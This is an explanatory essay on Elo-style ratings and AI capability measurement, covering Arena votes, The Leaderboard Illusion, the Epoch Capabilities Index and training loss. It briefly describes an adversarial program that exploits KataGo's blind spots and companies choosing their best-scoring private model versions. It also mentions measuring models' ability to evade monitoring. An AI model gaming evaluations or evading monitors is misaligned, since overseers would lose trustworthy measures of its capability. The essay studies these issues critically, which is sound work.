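Games also differ in how many rating points separate their worst and best players. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) calls this distance the game's playing-level complexity. It extends an older measure, depth, which is the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% score corresponds to a 70-point difference in rating, so a range of 700 points allows a chain of about eleven players.

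The paper lists a depth of at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker. These figures are rough, since they come from different sources and some do not follow the 60% rule. For 9×9 Go, for example, the paper gives a range of about 2,200 points and a depth of 14, but the rule would give 32.

The measure is more informative when the same players try different games. Cauwet and colleagues had fifteen versions of a Go program, which ran from 50 to 750 simulated games per move, play on a 9×9 board. In ordinary Go, 349 points separated the weakest from the strongest. In Killall-Go, where White wins by keeping a single stone alive, the gap was as much as 1,690 points. The programs had the same range of computation in both games, so a 100-point gain reflected a quite different increase in computation in each. The result is fragile, however, because a few large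 jumps between neighbouring versions accounted for much of the range in Killall-Go.

A long scale doesn't always mean there is much to learn. Cauwet and colleagues point out that a contest over who was born first would be extremely deep, since the older person always wins and a chain of players could include the whole population. Even in Go, someone could build a long chain of useless programs. Each would mark its number on the board with its opening stones and resign to any program with a better number. Playing-level complexity therefore makes sense only for a stated set of reasonable players.

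A difficult game can also have a short rating scale. Backgammon and poker are hard to play well, but luck decides many individual games, so a better player's score stays close to 50%.

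## How the pool of opponents shapes a rating

Players gain rating points only by scoring better than expected against other rated players, so a rating also depends on who those players are. Expected scores depend only on the differences between ratings, so an improvement that all players share doesn't change anyone's rating. The program that gains 50 points a year gains them against its own older versions. Its rating would stay flat if it played only rivals that improved just as fast.

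### When everyone improves together

Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for a shared improvement of this kind among human players. In September 2020, the free chess engine Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions, starting with version 12. That version was about 130 Elo points stronger than the previous one, and anyone with a laptop could study with it. The two economists compared 2.9 million classical tournament games from the five years before the Covid pandemic with 800,000 from September 2021 to November 2023.

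The median rating fell only slightly, from 1951 before the pandemic to 1928 after it, but the share of drawn games rose from about 24% to 28% and showed no sign of falling back. The rise was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours, so changes in who was playing explain little of it.

Draws are more common between stronger players, so Ben-Moshe and Genesove worked out which pre-pandemic rating best matched the draws at each later rating:

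pre-pandemic equivalent = 560 + 0.792 × post-pandemic rating

Two players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as two rated 2144 before it. For two players rated 1700, the earlier equivalent was 1906. A line relating the later ratings to the earlier ones, fitted only to the draws, also accounted for more than 90% of the change in how often White and Black won.

Ratings stayed the same because the extra draws replaced wins by both sides. If two players each win two fewer games in a hundred and draw four more, their scores don't change. Players with a 200-point rating advantage scored 0.01 to 0.03 points less per game, but that corresponds to only 10 to 30 rating points.

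It is less certain that people played better. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had the results but not the moves, and they don't know who studied with the new engine. The pandemic also moved much of chess online, which may have changed how players prepare and how many risks they take. More cautious players would draw more often without being any stronger. Comparing the players' moves with an engine's, as Regan does, would be a better test. In Go, where draws almost never happen, a shared improvement may not show up in the results. Ben-Moshe and Genesove cite a study that found such an improvement among Go professionals by checking their moves against an engine.

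### Inflation and deflation

Ratings can also drift when nobody's play changes. If two players have the same K, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so their game leaves the total number of points in the pool unchanged. The total changes when people join or leave.

Suppose ten players have an average rating of 1500, or 15,000 points between them. A girl joins at 1200, improves for some years and retires at 1600. She takes 400 more points than she brought, so the other ten are left with 14,600. Their average has dropped to 1460 although they play as well as ever, which is called deflation. If she had joined at 1200 with the skill of a player rated 1000 and quit when her rating had fallen to 1000, she would have left 200 points behind. The others would then average 1520, which is called inflation.

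Unequal values of K can offset the deflation. When a junior with a K of 40 beats an equally rated veteran with a K of 10, the junior gains 20 points and the veteran loses 5, so the pool gains 15 points. If the junior loses, the pool loses 15 points. Improving juniors win more often than their ratings predict, so on balance they add points to the pool. These gains need not cancel out the losses from deflation, and below 2000 they did not, which is why FIDE had to repair its scale in 2024.

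Deflation and a shared improvement both make today's 2000 player stronger than a 2000 player of ten years ago. We can partly tell them apart by following individuals, because deflation lowers the ratings of people whose play stays the same. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found no unusual fall. At every level they checked, players' ratings three years later were within 7 points of what earlier patterns predicted. Some of the shift among weaker players may still be deflation, since it is in the same direction as FIDE's repair.

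### How the best player can finish second

A game is transitive if A tends to beat C whenever A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C. Elo's formula also assumes additivity, which means that odds multiply along a chain of players, so their log-odds add up. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) showed that Elo can rank the wrong player first in a game that is transitive but not additive.

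If Player 1 beats each of two other players 55% of the time, and Player 2 beats Player 3 99% of the time, the obvious ranking is 1, 2, 3. Elo assumes that rating differences add, which means that odds multiply. Player 1 has odds of 1.22 to 1 over Player 2, who has odds of 99 to 1 over Player 3, so Player 1 should have odds of 121 to 1 over Player 3, but the true odds are 1.22 to 1.

Elo ratings settle when each player's actual total score matches the total that the formula predicts. Suppose everyone plays everyone else equally often. Of any two players, the one with the higher rating has the better expected score in their own games and also against every third player. The higher-rated player must therefore have the higher total, so the final ratings rank players by total score. In one round of games, the average totals are:

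Player 1: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

Player 2: 0.45 + 0.99 = 1.44

Player 3: 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46

Player 2 finishes first by crushing Player 3, despite usually losing to Player 1. To find out when this happens, let p be Player 1's chance of beating either opponent and q be Player 2's chance of beating Player 3. Player 2 ranks first if

(1 − p) + q > 2p, which means q > 3p − 1

If p is 0.55, Player 2 can take first place from Player 1 by beating Player 3 more than 65% of the time. If p is two-thirds or more, Player 1 can't lose first place, because Player 2 would have to beat Player 3 more than 100% of the time.

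In the original case, Player 2's rating comes out about 90 points above Player 1's and 257 above Player 3's. Each prediction from these ratings is off by about 18 percentage points.

| Pairing | True chance of winning | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against Player 2 | 55% | 37% |
| Player 1 against Player 3 | 55% | 73% |
| Player 2 against Player 3 | 99% | 81% |

More games would not help, because no three ratings can reproduce these results. The ratings also depend on the schedule. This table shows the other players' ratings when some pairings never take place, with Player 3's rating set to zero.

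| Pairings played | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 169 | 257 |
| 1 against 2, and 2 against 3 | 833 | 798 |
| 1 against 3, and 2 against 3 | 35 | 798 |
| 1 against 2, and 1 against 3 | 35 | 0 |

The players have the same skills in every row, yet Player 1's rating ranges from 763 points below Player 2's to 35 above. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever a game is not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings, however many games people play.

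Adding near-copies of a player also changes the schedule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one B in the pool, Elo predicts A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63%, because games against B mostly determine the ratings of both A and C.

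Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, u and v, and predicting the log-odds of player i against player j as

u(i) × v(j) − v(i) × u(j)

If every v is 1, this is the difference between two ratings, as in Elo. If v varies, the same gap in skill can produce near-certain wins between some players and near-even games between others, so the method ranks Player 1 first. It also predicted new results better than Elo did in several real games. But it gives each player two numbers, so a single line on a graph can no longer show whether a player's rise is steady.

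### Cycles

Some games are not transitive. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. Lanctot and colleagues note that Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts even games, although every result is certain. They also cite research that found such cycles among Go programs and in human chess.

A program's rating can rise steadily without any progress if its versions beat each other in a cycle. Suppose that each yearly version scores 57% against the previous one, but the versions rotate through three styles, so the fourth plays exactly like the first. If every version plays only its predecessor, the fourth will be rated about 150 points above the first. After forty years, the rating will have risen by about 2,000 points without the program improving. Its makers would discover this by testing a new version against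 several old ones.

In 2022, researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. One of its tricks was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surround and capture the whole ring before KataGo reacted. Yet human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, could easily beat the attacking program.

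No single Elo rating can describe the attacking program's strength, because its rating would depend on its opponents. It would settle more than 600 points above KataGo, one of the best players in the world, if it played only KataGo, but below amateurs if it played only them. KataGo's high rating accurately summarized its results against ordinary opponents, but did not predict how KataGo would do against an opponent unlike any in the pool.

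### Chatbot ratings from human votes

People now use the same mathematics to rank AI models. The best-known ranking is on the website Arena, formerly called LMArena and originally Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

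The site at first updated its ratings after each vote, as chess federations do after games. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that these ratings varied considerably. Most models don't change between votes, so there is no reason to give recent votes more weight. The site now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, choosing the scores that make those votes most probable.

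It also corrects for the look of the answers. LMSYS (2024) added the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items to the calculation:

log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + effect of style differences

The fit estimates how much each feature sways voters and removes that effect from the scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two further corrections for one type of vote. One corrects for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

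On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should get 64 of every 100 votes between them, counting ties as half, if their answers have a similar style. The lead measures voters' preferences, and nobody has to check whether the chosen answer is correct. Voters may also ask for things that both models do well.

Suppose one model wins 90% of votes on hard problems, but 90% of requests are easy and voters split evenly on those. Its overall share is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 54%, which gives it a lead of 28 Elo points. If every request were hard, it would lead by 382. The mix of requests affects the gap much as the choice of openings does between two chess engines, and a large gain in ability may add very little to a score.

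Voters can also be wrong. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI, rechecked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial reason to criticise amateur voters, and some disagreements may be matters of taste, but the result is still a reason not to treat votes as a measure of accuracy.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the site's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) was the most detailed criticism of the site, and examined two million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Companies could test unreleased models under codenames, and the site published a score only if a company released the model. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

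A company that tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score benefits from luck. Suppose it enters 27 identical copies, and random variation in the votes typically moves each score by 10 points. The best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar process but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

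They also tried it on the site, using models from Cohere, where several of them worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect would shrink to zero as new votes came in. The scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. In September 2025 the site began marking scores as preliminary for models it had tested before release, until enough new votes arrived.

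The reply is convincing about luck, since new votes do correct a lucky score, but they don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. Arena regards finding the version people prefer as a benefit of testing. The blogger Simon Willison objected that the site's first response avoided the main problem, which is that companies can pick the best of dozens of versions and keep the other scores secret. This does little harm if the winning version is also the most capable, but if it is only the most pleasing, the company's score rises without a matching rise in ability.

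An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that this can happen. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from Arena's site. When data from the site made up 70% of the mixture, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers. The experiment therefore can't show how many points a company would gain from human voters, but it shows that a model can improve at this kind of request without improving much at others.

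Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, while officially listing only 47 as retired. It showed some companies' models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for one from the smaller company Reka. If preferences were additive, this unevenness would mainly make some scores less precise, but if they are not, a score depends partly on which models the site happened to pair. Since July 2025, the site has given less weight to very frequent pairings, which reduces the imbalance but can't make up for missing votes between models that were never paired.

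### Scores in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1,527. Almost a year earlier, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had a different Google model in first place with 1,491. If the two ratings are comparable, the newer model should win about 55% of votes against the older one.

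Arena scores from different dates may not be quite comparable. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from conversations that had started with a single model, which brought in longer and harder requests. Scores also move by a few points for no obvious reason. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, for example, scored 1,500 in an earlier snapshot and 1,493 in November.

A rise of only 36 points in a year mainly reflects how often voters could see a difference they cared about. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard in February 2026 and had 1,503 points in November. The company's Claude Fable 5.2, released more than eight months after Opus 4.6, had 1,502. Visitors to the site liked the two models' answers about equally, but their ratings don't measure how much better the newer one is at difficult work.

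## Benchmark scores and indices of general AI capability

Visitors to Arena liked Claude Fable 5.2 no better than Claude Opus 4.6, but benchmarks show more of a difference between Claude models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with checkable answers, so its scores don't depend on what voters like. The research institute Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into an index of general capability. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is 7.5 points above Opus 4.6 on this index, which is about half a year's progress at the recent rate. The meaning of a point depends on the benchmark percentages that go into the index and on how Epoch combines them.

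### What a percentage leaves out

Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. The benchmark scores of a steadily improving model family would therefore stay flat, rise quickly, then flatten again.

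Guessing raises the floor. A model that knows nothing will average 25% on questions with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. For one benchmark, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (highest possible score − guessing score)

If guessing earns 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or 50%.

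Even between the floor and the ceiling, a gain of ten percentage points can be small or large. This table converts four such gains to log-odds and to the rating gain that would change the odds by the same factor.

| Score rises from | to | Odds multiply by | Gain in log-odds (natural logarithm) | Equivalent Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.25 | 0.81 | 141 |
| 45% | 55% | 1.49 | 0.40 | 70 |
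| 80% | 90% | 2.25 | 0.81 | 141 |
| 89% | 99% | 12.2 | 2.50 | 435 |

A model whose score rises from 10% to 20% doubles its right answers, while one whose score rises from 80% to 90% gets only an eighth more right but halves its mistakes. Log-odds treat successes and failures symmetrically, so the two gains are equal on that scale, and each is about twice as large as the gain from 45% to 55%.

Whether equal rises in a score are equal in practice depends on the task. Lewis, who doubted that chess skill is the same as the odds of winning, makes a similar point about benchmarks. An autopilot may be useless until its success rate is within a fraction of a percent of perfect. For scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate could be transformative, and raising it further matters less.

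### Questions as opponents

We can apply the Elo formula to a test by treating each question as an opponent. The model wins if it answers correctly and loses if it doesn't. Chess websites rate their puzzles this way.

Exam designers reached the same formula through item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the simplest one,

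chance of a right answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve. If we multiply every ability and difficulty by 173.7, this becomes the Elo formula exactly. A model one unit above a question has odds of 2.72 to 1 of answering it correctly, or a 73% chance, just like a chess player with a 174-point advantage.

Questions also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A second version of the model gives each question a slope:

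chance of a right answer = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 3. When a model's ability rises from −0.5 to 0.5, its chance of success rises from 38% to 62% on the first question and from 18% to 82% on the second.

Giving each question its own slope makes the statistical model fit real tests better. Unlike in Elo, however, the same gain in ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a different factor on each question.

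### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues apply this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The method can compare models that never took the same test if other models' scores link the tests. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard test and also scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and both tests have a slope of 1, the old model is at 0 and the third model is at 2, because σ(2) is 88%. The third model's 12% score puts it 2 units below the hard test, so the hard test and the new model are both at 4.

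If the hard test's slope is 2, the third model's score of 12% puts it only 1 unit below the test's difficulty. That moves the new model from 4 to 3, even though no model's score has changed. To find the slope, we need another model that took both tests. A model that scored 95% on the easy test is at 3, so it should score 27% on the hard test if the slope is 1 and 50% if the slope is 2.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties and slopes of 38 benchmarks together. They looked for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. They had 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

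The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A one-unit gain in capability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by 2.72.

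The public version of the index uses more memorable numbers. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Their scores in the paper were 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the public index. As with Elo ratings, the ratio of two scores has no meaning, so these scores don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

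### What the index found

Between 2023 and late 2025, the capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The rise was nearly linear, even though the fit uses neither release dates nor compute. The growth rate also didn't depend on a few benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the resulting rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

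They also checked whether companies had raised their scores by training for particular tests. Models came out only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements than on others. That is less than three months' progress, and it could be due to chance.

Equal gains on the index require multiplying compute, much as they do in chess. Within families of Meta's Llama models, which share their training methods and data, capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Ten times the compute added about 0.39 units. At that rate, a year's progress of 0.55 units would take 26 times as much compute if training methods stayed the same. This estimate is rough, and separate estimates for the three Llama families range from about 16 times to nearly 100 times. But better methods added roughly 0.3 units a year even without extra compute.

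The most surprising result is Ho and colleagues' estimate that GPT-5 was a larger advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 was on GPT-3, since many people found it a smaller one. They write that the later jump was "possibly twice as large", but their estimates put it at 1.6 times the earlier one, as the top row of this table shows. I have added two other ways of expressing the same results.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Earlier jump | Later jump |
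|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in the paper's units | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Predicted score on WinoGrande | 73% | 83% | 93% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Exponential of capability | 2.7 | 5.1 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 8.5 |

Depending on the row, the later jump is the same size as the earlier one, 1.6 times as large, or 3.7 times as large. All three rows contain the same information, as Felten's Elo and ExpElo graphs did. The estimate for GPT-3 is uncertain because few of its benchmark scores were available. Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have disappointed people because they had already used the many models released between it and GPT-4.

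### Where the intervals come from

Lewis argues that the equal steps on Epoch's index come from the link function, not from the benchmark results. On the logistic curve, raising a score from 80% to 90% takes twice as much added capability as raising it from 45% to 55%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, both gains would take the same amount.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The logistic curve did slightly better on two standard criteria for choosing between models, and both did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. Lewis is therefore right that we can't tell from the data which curve to use.

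He considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve would mostly alter small gaps between neighbouring models. Even replacing each model's index score with its rank gives a graph of much the same shape, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

His more serious objection is that the index uses the same curve for every benchmark and only shifts or stretches it. On every test, whether it covers coding or general knowledge, going from 10% to 20% must then take the same gain in capability as going from 80% to 90%. There is no particular reason to expect this. Without the assumption, the scores can still rank the models, but they no longer show how far apart the models are in capability.

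A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and report that several Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. If Epoch added more coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise on the index without any change in what they can do.

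### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that a line with a bend in April 2024 fitted the top models' scores on the index, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was weak evidence of a speed-up by itself, because the same method also detected one, on average, 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

A later analysis by Epoch AI went back to December 2021 and found a similar bend, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The analysts resampled the data 2,000 times, and a line with a bend did better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. But they had only 17 record-setting models, and the 90% confidence interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 times to 3.1 times.

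Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the 90% interval for the bend ends in August. A sudden jump in scores could explain the mismatch, because a continuous line must start climbing before the jump to reach the higher scores.

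### Could new benchmarks have caused the bend?

Lewis offers another explanation, which is that progress could seem to accelerate because the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models.

Suppose models gain a steady 1 unit a year in general knowledge and 3 units a year in reasoning. If the older benchmarks are three-quarters knowledge and one-quarter reasoning, an index based on them rises by 1.5 units a year. If the newer ones are one-quarter knowledge and three-quarters reasoning, the index rises by 2.5. The index therefore rises faster after the benchmarks change, even though the models are improving at the same rates as before.

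The slopes could have a similar effect. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep when he removed the penalty for extreme values. Steeper slopes don't distort the scores if the fit estimates them correctly, but underestimating them would exaggerate recent gains. In the example with the easy and hard tests, treating a slope of 2 as a slope of 1 moved the new model from 3 to 4.

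Epoch's April 2026 report tested the speed-up more thoroughly. Epoch AI took four measures of progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to each and checked how well the curves predicted later models. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration:

- the capabilities index itself
- an index built only from mathematics questions
- METR's time horizons, which rate models by how long their tasks take humans

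Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, fit these measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch prepared the data in four different ways, so the timing of releases is unlikely to explain it.

The fourth measure, from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

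These tests make it very likely that the index bends, but they can't rule out that changes in the benchmarks bent it. The mathematics index helps somewhat, because a shift from general knowledge to mathematics can't explain a bend in mathematics alone. Lewis replies that only one of its component benchmarks predates 2024, and that its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the later ones. He thinks the time horizons may have a similar flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark, fits his explanation well. He also says that his evidence is far from conclusive and that he may be seeing what he would like to see.

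Comparing companies gives some evidence against him. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observed that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. If sharper benchmarks had stretched the whole scale, Anthropic's scores should have sped up in 2024 too. The comparison is weaker evidence against Lewis's point about the mixture of tests, because new reasoning benchmarks would mainly raise the scores of companies whose models had become good at reasoning.

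Models probably did begin to improve faster at mathematics and coding, but the doubling on the graph does not reliably show how much faster. Epoch warns against generalising beyond these subjects. Both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check answers, and progress may not have sped up in subjects where checking is harder.

### The latest scores

Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 show that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before them. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 159 to 166. Extending the trend gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174.

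The website Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data, has since put the highest score at 174. This would be at the top of the predicted range, but the two figures may not be quite comparable. Globaia gives 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023, while Epoch's September data gave 126. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, and only the two reference models are sure to keep their scores. In an earlier version, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September it was slightly behind.

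### How AI companies use capability indices

The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* report that Anthropic built its own version of the index, combining internal and public benchmarks, and introduced it in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. This version can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests, which is useful because nobody runs every test on every model.

The company's index entered a public debate in November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic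 in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR published a graph of Anthropic's index with a recent trend of 29 points a year, about twice Epoch's rate for the best models from all companies. The two indices have similar scales. Both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's and 147 on Epoch's.

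How sharply the graph bends depends on which models the line runs through. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it without trend lines, with public models only, and with only the largest models of their time. dprkay interpreted the data as a substantial jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain the data, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits it quite well.

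Even a clear bend in the index would not show what caused it. Some people think Anthropic sped up because its researchers now use AI to write code and run experiments. nostalgebraist asks why the speedup could not come from large-scale reinforcement learning, with the benefit reaching Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Each company's growth rate has roughly doubled once, and OpenAI's doubled before AI agents could have helped much. Both explanations predict the same bend, so choosing between them requires evidence about how the research is done. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some measures of this kind, covering how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its compute.

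That document also says AI systems are becoming "exponentially more powerful". The index can't support this, since its scores have risen in roughly straight lines, and exponentiating them would need the same kind of justification that Felten's ExpElo needs.

Companies are also considering whether to use such measures to limit the pace of development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but objected that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single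 AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

An index could work as a limit of this kind even if Lewis is right about its intervals. To decide whether a model has passed 170, a company needs to know only that higher scores mean more capable models, and rescaling the index would move the limit along with the scores. But a rule that allowed at most 10 points of growth a year would permit a larger or smaller real advance each year, depending on how the benchmarks and the link function had spaced the points.

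## Training loss and what a model can do

AI developers can also track progress without opponents, voters or exam questions, by measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The measure, called loss, is an average over the text, and it is lower when the model assigns higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, because most other methods only harness the intelligence it produces. Pachocki also wants companies to base common limits on loss. Loss often falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, but a particular ability may improve steadily, appear suddenly or even get worse.

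### How loss is calculated

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model goes through a huge amount of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss on that token = −ln(p)

Suppose the next token is "Paris". A model that gives it a 90% chance has a loss of 0.11 on that token, one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.61. A model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

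Loss can't fall to zero on ordinary text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If a document lists the results of fair coin tosses, even a perfect model can only give each result a probability of 50%, so its loss stays at 0.69 per toss. The lowest loss any model could reach is the irreducible loss, and anything above it is reducible. For ordinary text, researchers have to estimate the irreducible loss from the level where the loss curve seems to flatten.

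### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of training data and the compute. As Neumann and Gros explain, each law holds only while the other two resources aren't holding the model back. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the exponents by adjusting the training schedule. Their version goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla. In its simplest form, the law for compute is

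reducible loss = A × compute^(−α)

where A and α are constants. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate that halving the reducible loss under Chinchilla scaling takes about 90 times the compute. This makes α about 0.15, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss that is left.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above |
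|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

On ordinary axes, a graph of training loss against compute drops steeply and then flattens. It becomes a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic and we have subtracted the irreducible loss. A graph of Elo against compute needs a logarithmic axis only for compute, because an Elo rating is already the logarithm of playing strength.

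### From loss to right answers

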